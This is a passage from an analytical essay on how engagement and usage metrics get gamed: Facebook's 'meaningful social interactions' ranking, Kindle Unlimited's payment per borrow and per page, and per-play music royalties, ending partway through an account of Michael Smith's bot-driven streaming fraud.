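where each *p* is the probability that this user will respond to this post in a particular way, each *w* is the weight of that response, and closeness reflects how near the user is to the poster. A 2% chance of a long comment added 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 to the sum, as much as a 60% chance of a like.

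Even without the closeness factor, a machine-learning model could have learned whether people engaged more with friends than with brands. Narayanan therefore thinks Facebook's engineers added the factor to counter the algorithm's focus on engagement. They seem to have accepted less engagement in the short term in the hope of increasing long-term user satisfaction, which the algorithm could not measure.

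But closeness on Facebook was itself only a proxy. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a May 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking had made online friendship a weaker sign that two people care about each other. The feed rarely shows people posts from friends whose interests they do not share, so they have little reason to avoid adding more friends. Some colleagues disagreed with the employee's argument.

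### Why quarrels scored well

"Congratulations on the new baby, Anna" and "You people are ruining this country" each contain six different words, so both would count as significant comments on the 2018 scale. Arguments also tend to produce more comments than congratulations do, because each reply prompts another.

In 2018, BuzzFeed published a post of this kind, a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with one another about race. At 15 points each, those comments would be worth 240,000 likes, or 72,000 if the 0.3 multiplier for strangers applied to them all.

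People who disliked a post could also help it spread. In a December 2019 report quoted by CBS News, a Facebook researcher explained that users who commented to complain did not know the algorithm would count this as meaningful engagement and show them similar posts. Zuckerberg had once publicly advised a user to express dislike with the angry face, which had the same effect.

Reshares gave provocative posts another advantage. Suppose Ana shares a post from a page she follows, her friend Ben shares it again, and Ben's friend Carla, who knows neither Ana nor the page, sees it. Facebook's staff called this a "deep reshare", meaning that the viewer is not a friend or follower of the original poster. The ranking formula included a term, "downstream MSI", for the comments and shares a post was likely to attract as it passed along such a chain. Ana might therefore see the post near the top of her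 feed partly because it was likely to provoke people she had never met.

### What Facebook found

By some measures the change worked. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 showed the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But Facebook surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many thought their feeds had got worse. Facebook therefore had separate evidence about satisfaction, unlike YouTube in its 2012 announcement.

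It is less clear whether people spent less time on the site. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) reports Facebook's claim that they did. Facebook had announced the change less than three weeks before the article appeared on 31 January, and planned to introduce it over several months, so the claim is weak evidence of the new ranking's full effect. Time spent on the platform did fall in the August tests. But in a research note from November 2019, which Metz describes, employees wrote that relying on MSI throughout 2018 had increased the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. Both findings could be correct, since one concerns the whole platform and the other only the feed.

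#### Publishers

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive posts were spreading best. He said that news videos and articles about self-care or animals had trouble finding an audience, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He based this on BuzzFeed's figures and his observations of other publishers. He had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic in the first half of the year was 13% lower than in the previous six months.

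In a memo that November, a Facebook researcher who had analysed the company's data reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The pattern also held for 13 other popular publishers and websites. This is better evidence than Peretti's email, but it is still a correlation. A provocative headline can attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking, so the analysis does not show how much the 2018 change contributed.

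Traffic figures also give some reason to doubt that the new score simply rewarded outrage. Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost 46% of its traffic over the same period, while ABC News lost 12%. These losses fit Facebook's aim of showing people less from publishers. Even so, a publisher's angriest posts could have lost the fewest readers while its total traffic fell.

#### Political parties

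The claim about European parties comes from what the parties told Facebook. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team thought its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative. The team blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and they felt trapped in negative campaigning. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

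The 80% is the team's own estimate, and a party that has become more negative has a motive to blame Facebook. But admitting to such a change is embarrassing, and parties in several countries described the same incentive. American Republicans had a different complaint. Their representatives met Facebook executives in June 2018, and Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, believed that the company wanted to limit the spread of conservative videos.

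Constella Intelligence, a digital security firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish social and political debate rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. This does not show whether Facebook's ranking change contributed to the rise, because the period began before the change and the Catalan dispute would have made people angrier anyway.

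#### Reshares

Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", though this might mean only that people like to pass on such material. The company also tested reducing the influence of downstream MSI on civic and health posts, and false content then spread less. These tests are much better evidence about the algorithm than the complaints from parties and publishers, because Facebook changed the ranking and measured the result. It adopted the change for civic and health posts in spring 2020.

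In 2019 Facebook also created test accounts for three imaginary users: one in India, an American conservative and an American liberal. The accounts engaged only with what Facebook recommended. Within days the liberal account was receiving hostile memes about the Republican senator Mitch McConnell, and the conservative one was receiving material from the QAnon conspiracy theory. The Indian account's feed filled with violent images related to border skirmishes with Pakistan. These examples illustrate a feedback loop, but they don't show how common the experience was, because there was only one account for each imaginary user. Facebook's recommendations of groups and pages also contributed to what the Indian account saw, so the MSI score was not the only cause.

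### Engagement bait and page networks

Engagement bait is a post that asks people for a comment, a share or a tag, whatever they think of the content. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that until late 2020 a comment consisting only of "yes" or a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and that people often used such comments to game the feed. If a shop offered a discount code to anyone who commented "yes" and 200 people did so, their comments would count as much as 3,000 likes, even though they would mean little to anyone except as a way of getting the code.

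In late 2017, when some Facebook employees raised the risk of controversial posts, colleagues replied that the company was already working hard not to promote engagement bait. Cameron and colleagues note that employees later described a plan to stop engagement bait, bullying and excessive commenting from counting towards the metric. In autumn 2020 Facebook stopped counting single-character comments, such as a full stop. Read literally, the rule would still count a "yes". When the company announced the change internally, employees were still complaining about spammy photos that promised a discount code in return for an "OK" or a "Yes".

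Networks of pages run from abroad used a more organised method. In October 2019 Jeff Allen, a data scientist at Facebook, finished an internal report on "troll farms", organisations that publish provocative material in bulk. MIT Technology Review obtained the report in 2021. The blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2021) quotes the magazine as saying that people in Kosovo and Macedonia were running about 15,000 pages with mostly American audiences. Together, the pages reached 140 million US users a month. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) reports that the networks mainly targeted Christians, Black Americans and Native Americans.

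Allen counted the pages as if they were one, so the figure is their combined audience rather than that of any single page. It does not measure how many posts each person saw or whether anyone believed them. Three-quarters of the people reached had not followed any of the pages, so the pages depended heavily on Facebook's software to show their posts to strangers.

Troll farms copied posts that had already attracted a lot of engagement and published them as their own. This avoided much of the uncertainty that ordinary creators face about whether a post will do well. It also meant that the engagement could be genuine, with real Americans liking, sharing and commenting.

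Allen left Facebook that month. According to the former employee who supplied the report, he left partly because he felt the company's leaders had "effectively ignored" his research. Just before publishing its article in September 2021, MIT Technology Review found that five of the pages in the report were still active.

### The angry reaction

Facebook introduced "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" buttons in 2016, and from 2017 it counted each of these reactions as five likes. It reasoned that choosing an emoji took slightly more effort than tapping "like" and suggested a stronger feeling. In an internal message board post reproduced by Nieman Lab (2021), an employee asked whether this would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable content. A post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while a story about a political fight could draw angry reactions, each worth five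 times as much.

In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four times that of a like. The following year its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on false, toxic or low-quality posts about civic affairs and health. Staff proposed different weights for different emotions, but the company rejected the plan at the last minute. One employee wrote that "the voice of caution won out" because Facebook did not want to judge between emotions. In 2020 the company reduced all the reactions to 1.5 points. That September it gave "angry" a weight of zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2.

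After the change, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Their activity on the site did not fall. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off after all, though they do not give the size of the improvement. Facebook also changed the other reactions and stopped counting single-character comments at around the same time. Unless the data scientists tested the angry reaction separately, some of the benefit may have come from those changes.

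Several critics thought the press had misread the documents. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complained that the Washington Post, which published Merrill and Oremus's article, had focused on anger although Facebook had given all five new reactions the same weight. Reason (2021) added that people clicked "love" far more often than "angry", 11 billion times a week against 429 million. There were also 63 billion likes a week. At the original weights, angry reactions would have earned about 2.1 billion points a week, "love" 55 billion and likes 63 billion, so anger would account for under 2% of the combined total.

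Facebook did not set out to reward anger in particular, as the critics say, but even a small share of all points can matter a great deal to a particular post, and angry reactions were concentrated on the sort of posts that Facebook was trying to limit. A false story about vaccines with 1,000 angry reactions would have earned 5,000 points from them. Comments may have mattered more than angry or heart reactions, since a long comment was worth six angry reactions.

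### Attempts to correct the score

Facebook could already limit harmful posts by lowering their scores. Halving a score usually pushed the post far down people's feeds. In 2019, however, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a small number scored as much as a billion, and a post with that score would stay at the top of the feed even after its score was halved. To encourage live video, Facebook also gave it a weight of up to 600, which employees blamed for the very rapid spread of several poor videos. The company capped the weight at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

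Facebook judged other corrections by their effect on MSI itself. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the successful limit on downstream MSI beyond civic and health posts. She wrote afterwards that he was willing to test the idea but would not introduce it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". If some of the interactions counted in MSI were quarrels over false stories, a correction that removed them would lower the score and so look like a failure.

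Facebook also reduced the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020, but left the weight of comments high. Narayanan suspects that this second change backfired too, because divisive posts reliably get comments, but he says that nobody outside Facebook can be sure without further documents. A former social media producer at Fox News described posting divisive material to get comments.

A later experiment was less encouraging than the angry-reaction change. In early 2021 Facebook used surveys to train software to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world", and found that posts that reached more people were more likely to be among them. The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook introduced a weaker one. Removing the angry reaction may have had unusually little effect on app use because so few people used that reaction.

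Facebook's concern for growth also affected how much it relied on MSI. In April 2018 employees found that the metric was reducing the number of Indians who used the Android app each day. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video. Early in 2019 its ranking team concluded that MSI no longer helped increase visits, and that improving the ranking of public posts would work better.

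In defence of the 2018 change, a Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking, and had tested several versions of MSI before launch. Andy Stone, another spokesman, denied that a ranking change could be the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Stone's argument is a fair answer to anyone who blames the algorithm for polarisation as a whole, but it does not address the narrower complaint from Peretti and the Polish party that the score made hostile posts a better way to reach people.

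Lars Backstrom, Facebook's vice president of engineering, came closer to accepting that complaint. "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited", he said, and the company had a team to find and limit such cases. By August 2021 Facebook was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

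Meta, as the company has called itself since 2021, has also described how it tries to distinguish good comments from bad ones. *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, which was online in March 2026, lists the predictions that decide the order of comments under a post. The software estimates how likely a viewer is to like a comment and how likely the comment is to be spam, abuse or a violation of the rules. Meta demotes comments that are likely to be any of these. The signals include whether viewers are likely to hide or report the comment and whether its writer has broken the rules before. A six-word insult can therefore sink to the bottom of a discussion, but whether it still helps the post spread depends on how Facebook ranks the feed, which it does separately.

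## Kindle Unlimited and payment by pages read

Facebook's score affected most creators' income indirectly, by influencing how many people saw their posts. Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription service, pays authors directly according to a count of how much their books are used. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee to borrow books, many of them by authors who publish through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing platform. Because subscribers do not buy individual books, Amazon needs another way to decide how much to pay each author.

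Kindle Unlimited paid authors per borrow from its launch in July 2014 until the end of June 2015, and has paid them per page read since then. The change comes close to a natural experiment, because Amazon replaced the metric on a known date while the shop and many of its authors stayed the same. The case also helps to separate the fast.ai textbook's two claims, one about software and one about people. Amazon's payments depend on what subscribers do, not on a model's predictions, so people could exploit the payment rule without any help from a recommender.

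### Payment per borrow

Under the first rule, Amazon set aside a fund each month and divided it equally among all borrows in which the subscriber had read at least 10% of the book. The Authors Guild, a professional body for American writers, noted that a work the length of a short story earned the same fee as a 500-page novel. In June 2015 the fund was $11.3 million and the fee was $1.35 per borrow, according to the blog post *228 KENPs is average read per borrow on Kindle Unlimited*. The fee had stayed between $1.33 and $1.37 in the previous three months.

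A 20-page pamphlet earned its author $1.35 once a subscriber had read two pages. A 400-page novel earned the same sum only once a subscriber had read 40 pages, and nothing more for the other 360. But if the novelist split the book into 20 parts and sold each as a separate title, a subscriber who read them all would generate 20 borrows, worth $27.

The Authors Guild reported that some writers responded by flooding the service with excerpts and short works, and even publishing books one chapter at a time. Some of this was harmless, since plenty of people like short stories. But splitting a finished novel into 20 parts to collect 20 fees gave readers nothing extra and took money from other authors.

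### Payment per page

In an announcement reprinted by BroadwayWorld, Amazon said authors had asked it to match payments more closely to the length of books and how much of them customers read. From 1 July 2015 it paid for each page a subscriber read, but only the first time. It measured length in "Kindle Edition Normalized Pages", a standardised unit meant to stop authors from adding pages by using larger type. If *F* is the month's fund, *p* the number of an author's pages that subscribers read and *P* the total for all authors, then

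payment = *F* × *p* / *P*.

Dodecahedron Books' *Thoughts on Kindle Unlimited, V2* (2015) reported that the rate per page, *F*/*P*, was 0.578 cents in July 2015. The table compares the last month under the old rule with the first month under the new one.

| What one subscriber does | June 2015 | July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the 20-page pamphlet | $1.35 | $0.12 |
| Gives up on the novel after 30 pages | $0 | $0.17 |
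| Gives up on the novel after 50 pages | $1.35 | $0.29 |
| Finishes the 400-page novel | $1.35 | $2.31 |
| Finishes the novel in 20 separate parts | $27.00 | $2.31 |

Authors no longer gained by splitting a novel into parts. A borrow earned more than before only if the subscriber read at least 234 pages. In June, subscribers had read an average of 228 pages per borrow, which would have earned $1.32 at the new rate, so the change mostly moved money from short books to long ones that people kept reading.

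Pages read are also a better proxy for satisfaction than borrows. Someone who reaches page 400 of a novel has probably enjoyed it, but a subscriber who borrows a pamphlet and reads two pages may just be finding out what it is. Dodecahedron Books, whose science fiction titles were 1,000 to 1,100 standardised pages long, could now earn about $6 when a subscriber finished one. It said the new rates obviously encouraged writers to produce longer works.

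### Skipping to the last page

The security expert Bruce Schneier explains in *Amazon Unlimited Fraud*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security, that a Kindle can detect which page someone is on but not whether they have read the book. A subscriber who followed a link from the first page to the last could therefore appear to Amazon to have read every page in between.

By April 2016 the press was covering the resulting scams, in articles such as Consumerist's *Amazon Unintentionally Paying Scammers To Hand You 1000 Pages Of Crap* (2016). The middle pages of a scam book could contain anything, including repeated or unrelated text, because nobody was supposed to read them. At the July 2015 rate, an author needed credit for about 173,000 pages read to earn $1,000. That total could come from 433 people finishing a 400-page novel, or from 58 people tapping a link to the end of a 3,000-page file.

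In a related practice known as book stuffing, an author would publish a new novel of perhaps 300 pages and fill the back of the file with other material, such as older books. At 0.578 cents a page, the novel alone would earn $1.73 from a subscriber who finished it. A file stuffed to 3,000 pages could earn $17.34 if the subscriber reached the end.

Book stuffing is harder to judge than the link to the last page, which is plainly fraud because it makes unread pages count as read. Some subscribers may be glad of several extra novels in one file and read them all. Stuffing becomes gaming when the author adds material only to lengthen the book.

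Authors gained by making books shorter while Amazon paid per borrow, and by making them longer once it paid per page read. This is good evidence that the payment rule determined which exploit people chose, since a general preference for short or long books would not have reversed when the rule changed. But nobody outside Amazon has counted the stuffed books or the novels split into parts, so the comparison does not show which rule did more damage.

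### Who lost the money

Fake pages cost other authors money because they increase *P* while *F* stays the same. Suppose an $11 million fund pays for 1.9 billion genuine pages, or 0.579 cents a page. Scammers then add 100 million fake pages, equivalent to about 33,000 people skipping to the end of a 3,000-page file. The rate falls to 0.55 cents, the scammers collect $550,000, and every honest author loses 5%. The novelist now earns $2.20 from a finished book instead of $2.32. None of these authors could tell from a royalty statement that fake pages had lowered the rate.

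Amazon decided the size of the payment pool, so successful scams did not increase what it paid. *Authors lose out again in Amazon pay-per-page scam*, a news article archived by News Sniffer, argued that Amazon therefore had little motivation to look hard for scammers. The pool had grown from $11 million one summer to $15 million by the time of the article.

Amazon would also suffer if enough authors left or subscribers tired of junk. It does not fix the fund in advance. It announces the amount the month after the reading takes place, and says it reviews the size every month to keep the programme attractive to authors. It could therefore add money to make up for fake pages, and so bear some of the loss itself. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever done so.

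### How Amazon responded

Early enforcement was patchy. According to the archived article, Amazon made one author change his book's layout after noticing the book through his paid advertising, but it missed many books that weren't advertised.

In late 2017 Amazon introduced automated systems to detect fraud. According to *Kindle Unlimited – A Cheater Magnet*, a post on the writer David Gaughran's website, these seemed to catch more innocent authors than cheats. In June 2018 Amazon removed several prominent offenders from the Kindle store. One had run a competition to manipulate reviews, another had used tricks to inflate page counts, and a third had stuffed books. The first removal came only after people had exposed the business on social media, and the post says the sanctions were far from comprehensive.

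Amazon also limited how much a book could earn from a single reader. By March 2019, its help page, as copied in *Royalties in Kindle Unlimited and Kindle Owners’ Lending Library* (2019), included this limit and a third version of the method for counting pages. *Amazon KDP Select Program Global Fund (USA)* gives the limit as 3,000 standardised pages per title per customer.

The 3,000-page cap made a 10,000-page file pointless, but it was still more than seven times the length of a 400-page novel. At the July 2015 rate, one borrow could earn $17.34, which is more than a subscriber pays for a month even at the 2026 price of $12. The cap also applied to each title separately, so a scammer could publish more titles.

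### Authors who say they did nothing wrong

Automated enforcement has also drawn complaints. Umstattd (2026), in *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors*, describes authors who find that Amazon has closed their accounts, removed all their books, and suspended or kept the royalties it owed them. Amazon's email gives no reason, or one too vague to understand. WritersWeekly's *16 Possible Reasons Why Amazon KDP Permanently Closed Your Account* describes an author who lost $38,000 in unpaid royalties and access to his sales reports. WritersWeekly also claims that about 90% of closed accounts never reopen, but cites only "Google" for the figure.

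Amazon's case for strict enforcement is partly that authors are paid from a shared fund, so payments for fake reading reduce what honest authors receive. Amazon forbids authors to reward subscribers for reading their books, whether with cash, gift certificates, contest entries or bonus content, and says it monitors the service for manipulation. Explaining each account closure in detail might also show cheats what to avoid next time.

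When cheating is rare, even fairly accurate software can accuse more honest authors than dishonest ones. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 authors cheat, and the software catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag 950 cheats and 1,980 honest authors. These numbers are invented. Amazon has not published the real ones, and nobody can work out the error rate from complaints alone, since some of the people who protest their innocence may be guilty. But the example shows why honest authors need to know exactly what they are accused of and have a person to appeal to, particularly when Amazon can keep the money.

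### AI-written books

Hidden Gems Books, a company that offers services to authors, describes people who collected royalties by having click-farm bots page through AI-generated books. Such bots were already a problem, but AI made it much easier to supply them with books. The fraud is the fake reading, not the use of AI. If a subscriber knowingly borrows an AI-written romance and enjoys it to the end, the page count has measured what Amazon wanted.

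Amazon responded in September 2023 by limiting each publisher to three new titles a day. Publishers Weekly quoted the company as saying that it had not "seen a spike in our publishing numbers" and expected the change to affect very few publishers. The Authors Guild confirmed the figure with Amazon and noted that earlier limits had existed. Since that month, Amazon has also required authors to tell it about AI-generated content. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared archived versions of the guidelines and found the same wording throughout.

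Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026). They found that books containing AI text made up more than half of 2025 releases and that people used them less than other books. They also estimated that AI books had made consumers modestly better off.

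*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked at what happened to the other books on sale. The researchers ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding titles with almost no sales activity. In 20% of the books, the software flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated. These books took 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue during roughly their first three months on sale. No book in the sample disclosed whether it contained AI text.

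Their headline comparison exaggerates the crowding. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. But the sample contains nothing published before 2023, so it started small. Even if the same number of books came out every quarter, the catalogue would be 13 times as large in the thirteenth quarter as in the first, and revenue would probably grow less because older books tend to sell less than new ones.

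A fairer test in the same study compares books over the same period around their launch. Revenue per selling book fell between 2023 and 2025 in six of eight genre groups. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven and rose by 35% in the eighth, which combined fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. AI books arrived latest in that group and were least common there. This pattern would be expected if AI books were taking sales from the rest, though a growing taste for fantasy would also explain the rise.

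Books without AI text led heavily AI-written books in share of sales, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles belonged to Kindle Unlimited. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that subscribers choose from a shared pool, so each new AI book competes for the same borrows, but they do not claim that the subscription caused the difference. Their sales records do not separate purchases from page reads, and they calculated revenue by multiplying units by the retail price, so the study cannot show how much of Amazon's monthly fund went to AI-written books.

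One of the researchers told Rogelberg (2026, *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*) that a little-known author's book might not appear among the related titles because AI books fill the list. That is plausible, but the study had no data on Amazon's recommendations. An Amazon spokesperson told Rogelberg that the company continually strengthens its safeguards and removes books that break its guidelines, "whether AI-generated or not".

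A week after that article, on 21 September 2026, Amazon cut the limit to two new titles per format per week. *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Amazon had introduced a limit of ten only the year before. Amazon's notice did not mention AI, but Holloway thinks AI-generated titles are clearly the reason. He likens Amazon's stated aim, a positive publishing experience for all authors, to the reasoning of Kobo, a rival bookseller. Kobo rejected 45% of the titles people tried to upload, partly to give its staff more time for human authors.

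The new limit allows 104 e-books a year. It would hinder someone like "Coral Hart", who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names, unless she could spread them over several accounts. It would not affect the most successful AI-assisted author name that Chakrabarty and colleagues found, whose eight books brought in $1.7 million from customers. The limit also applies equally to a human author with a large backlist to publish and to someone generating books with AI.

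Amazon renamed the service Kindle+ on 21 October 2026 and added audiobooks for American subscribers, including some read by a computer-generated voice. Engadget's *Amazon rebrands Kindle Unlimited to Kindle+* reports that the price stayed at $12 a month. The October fund was $67.7 million, plus $3.4 million in bonuses, according to the Amazon notices collected in Releasebot's *Kindle Direct Publishing Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

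Under the current rules in Amazon KDP's *Royalties in Kindle+*, the fund is still divided by share of use, but pages listened to now count as well as pages read. Amazon pays only once if a subscriber reads a page and later listens to it. The web page no longer mentions the 3,000-page cap, though Amazon may still apply it. Listening is weaker evidence of attention than reading, because an audiobook can keep playing after the listener falls asleep. Amazon says it will adjust the fund as it learns how customers use the two formats.

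## Music streaming and payment by plays

Music services divide most of their royalties much as Kindle Unlimited does, but they count plays instead of pages. On Spotify, a track earns a royalty once someone has played it for about 30 seconds, according to MusicRadar's *This change is about strengthening trust across the platform*. The rest of the song earns nothing more, so a listener who stops a nine-minute track after 31 seconds generates as much money as one who finishes it, and a listener who plays a two-minute song twice generates double.

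### How services divide the money

The money comes from a royalty pool, the equivalent of Amazon's monthly fund. *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), the indictment of a musician who defrauded several services, describes the system. Each service generally owes one percentage of its revenue to songwriters and publishers, and another to performers and record companies. The songwriters' money passes through collecting organisations such as the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit, and the performers' money through record companies and distributors, the firms that deliver music to the services.

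Both pools work by the same formula. If *R* is the pool for the month, *n* the number of plays of an artist's tracks and *N* the number of plays of everything on the service, then

payment = *R* × *n* / *N*.

The rate per play, *R*/*N*, is often less than a cent, and it falls whenever plays grow faster than revenue.

Suppose a service has only two subscribers, who each pay $10 a month, and $7 of each fee goes into the pool. Maria plays a jazz trio 100 times. Tom plays a pop star 900 times. The trio has a tenth of the plays, so it receives $1.40 of the $14, and the star receives $12.60. Maria has never played the star, but $5.60 of the $7 from her fee goes to him. Among millions of subscribers, too, people who play music all day direct more of the money than people who pay the same fee and listen only on Sundays.

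### Shorter songs and longer albums

Because every play counts equally, short tracks earn more per hour of listening. The table shows the revenue one person would generate by listening for eight hours, at an illustrative rate of half a cent a play.

| Length of each track | Plays in eight hours | Royalties |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes 30 seconds | 137 | $0.69 |
| 2 minutes 30 seconds | 192 | $0.96 |
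| 2 minutes | 240 | $1.20 |
| 32 seconds | 900 | $4.50 |

Hit songs got shorter as streaming spread. In *The economics of streaming is making songs shorter* (Quartz, 2019), Dan Kopf found that the average length of songs on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, fell from 3 minutes 50 seconds in 2013 to about 3 minutes 30 seconds in 2018. Both the timing and the direction of the change fit payment by plays.

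But hip-hop also took a larger share of the chart in the same years, and Billboard gave streaming more weight in 2012 and 2013. A chart that counts plays favours songs that people repeat, and short songs are easier to repeat, so the average song length on the chart could have fallen even if nobody had written shorter songs to earn more.

The 30-second threshold gives songwriters a reason to reach the chorus early, before the listener skips, but the evidence suggests that the payment rule did not start the trend towards shorter introductions. In *Drawing listener attention in popular music* (2018), the music theorist Hubert Léveillé Gauvin studied 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015 and found that instrumental introductions shrank from an average of more than 20 seconds to about 5. Spotify only reached the United States in 2011, so most of that period came before anyone there could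 earn royalties from it. Competition for attention, on the radio as well as online, explains the long decline more easily. Payment by plays may have reinforced the decline, but its effect is hard to measure because introductions were already getting shorter.

Artists can also get more plays by releasing more tracks. A composer who divides a nine-minute piece into three tracks can collect three royalties each time someone listens to the whole piece. Novelists once split their books on Kindle Unlimited for a similar reason. Dividing a piece doesn't prove gaming, since symphonies had separate movements long before Spotify. In 2017 the singer Chris Brown released an album of 45 songs. Besides the royalties, he had a chart incentive, because Billboard then counted 1,500 plays of an album's songs as one sale.

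Matt Farley went much further without breaking any rule. According to Engadget's *Alleged fraudster got $10 million in royalties*, he has written and recorded tens of thousands of songs about whatever people might search for, including celebrities, marriage proposals and, often, poop. They earned him around $200,000 in 2023. A child who asks a smart speaker for a song about poop and gets one is presumably satisfied, so at least some of these songs meet a real demand.

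### Silence and noise

In March 2014 the American funk band Vulfpeck released *Sleepify*, an album of ten silent tracks, each just over 30 seconds long. The band asked fans to play it on repeat while they slept and promised to spend the royalties on a tour with free admission. At the rate in the table, a fan with a $10 subscription would have generated $4.50 a night, or $135 in a month. Spotify removed the album after about seven weeks, by which time it had earned roughly $20,000.

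*Sleepify* is a borderline case. Real people chose to play it on their own accounts, and the band openly explained what it was doing. The fans also got a free concert, which they wanted. But the money came from a shared pool, so musicians who had nothing to do with the tour helped pay for it.

Recordings of rain or white noise create a more lasting problem for payment by plays. People play them for hours and may sleep better for it. Splitting a recording into 32-second tracks makes it no more useful to listeners, but it earns far more because each track counts as a separate play. When Spotify announced new royalty rules in November 2023, it complained that some suppliers cut noise tracks short for this reason. From 2024 it required recordings of noise or silence to last at least two minutes to earn royalties, and said it would pay for them at a fraction of the rate for music. Over an eight-hour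 night, the length requirement alone reduces the number of paid plays from 900 to at most 240.

### The Michael Smith case

American authorities arrested Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, in September 2024. Prosecutors accused him of using AI to create hundreds of thousands of songs and then streaming them billions of times (Neumeister, 2024). Smith later pleaded guilty to one of the three counts, so prosecutors never had to prove all their allegations at trial.

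From 2017, Smith had thousands of accounts created under invented names on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify, YouTube Music and other services. Automated programs, or bots, then used these accounts to continuously play music he owned. At times he had as many as 10,000 accounts running.

He had a small catalogue of his own, and he knew that an enormous number of plays for any one song would look suspicious, so he needed more songs. He first used a music publicist's catalogue, and later offered to inflate other musicians' plays for a fee or a share of their royalties, but neither gave him enough music.

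In 2018 Smith began working with the chief executive of an AI music company and a music promoter. In a February 2019 contract, the company agreed to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month in return for 15% of their streaming revenue or $2,000 a month, whichever was greater. In an email to Smith, the executive called what they were making "instant music". Smith gave the songs and artists randomly generated names, such as "Zygotic Washstands" for a song and "Calm Baseball" for an artist.

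By June 2019 Smith reported 88 million plays in total and about $110,000 a month. In February 2024 he boasted of over 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which works out at 0.3 cents a play. He had already been running the fraud with bots for about a year before he had any AI-generated songs, which removed the limit on how far he could expand it.

The US Department of Justice illustrated the value of a large catalogue by saying that if Smith spread a billion plays across tens of thousands of songs, each song would have only a couple of plays. The arithmetic is wrong, since a billion plays across 50,000 songs is 20,000 plays each.

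Companies suspected Smith early, but their warnings did little to stop him. A distributor warned him about one song in March 2018, and that October told him that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove his releases. A streaming service raised the matter with another of his distributors in March 2019, and the MLC stopped paying him in spring 2023. He denied wrongdoing each time, and his representatives assured the MLC that he was the "human" author of his songs. In April 2023 his bots played his music about 81 million times on YouTube Music's family plans. Taylor Swift's whole catalogue had 9.3 million plays on the same plans that month, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026).

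#### What one account could earn

In October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of his income. He had 52 cloud-computing accounts, each running 20 accounts on the streaming services, and he reckoned that each of those could play about 636 songs a day at an average royalty of half a cent. His figures are consistent:

52 × 20 = 1,040 accounts

1,040 × 636 = 661,440 plays a day

661,440 × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

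One account would therefore earn $3.18 a day, or $95.40 in a 30-day month. An individual Spotify subscription in the United States cost $9.99 at the time, so the account would earn more than nine times its fee. Smith typically bought family plans, which were cheaper per person. Spotify's family plan cost $14.99 for up to six people, or $2.50 each, so an account on a full plan would earn 38 times its cost. An account would still earn $57.24 a month at the 0.3 cents per stream implied by his later boast.

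The 636 daily plays amount to one every 2 minutes 16 seconds. A person who plays 20 songs a day would generate $3 a month at the same rate per play. If about $7 of a $9.99 fee goes into the pool, more than $88 of the $95.40 that a bot account takes out comes from other subscribers' fees.

#### How the case ended

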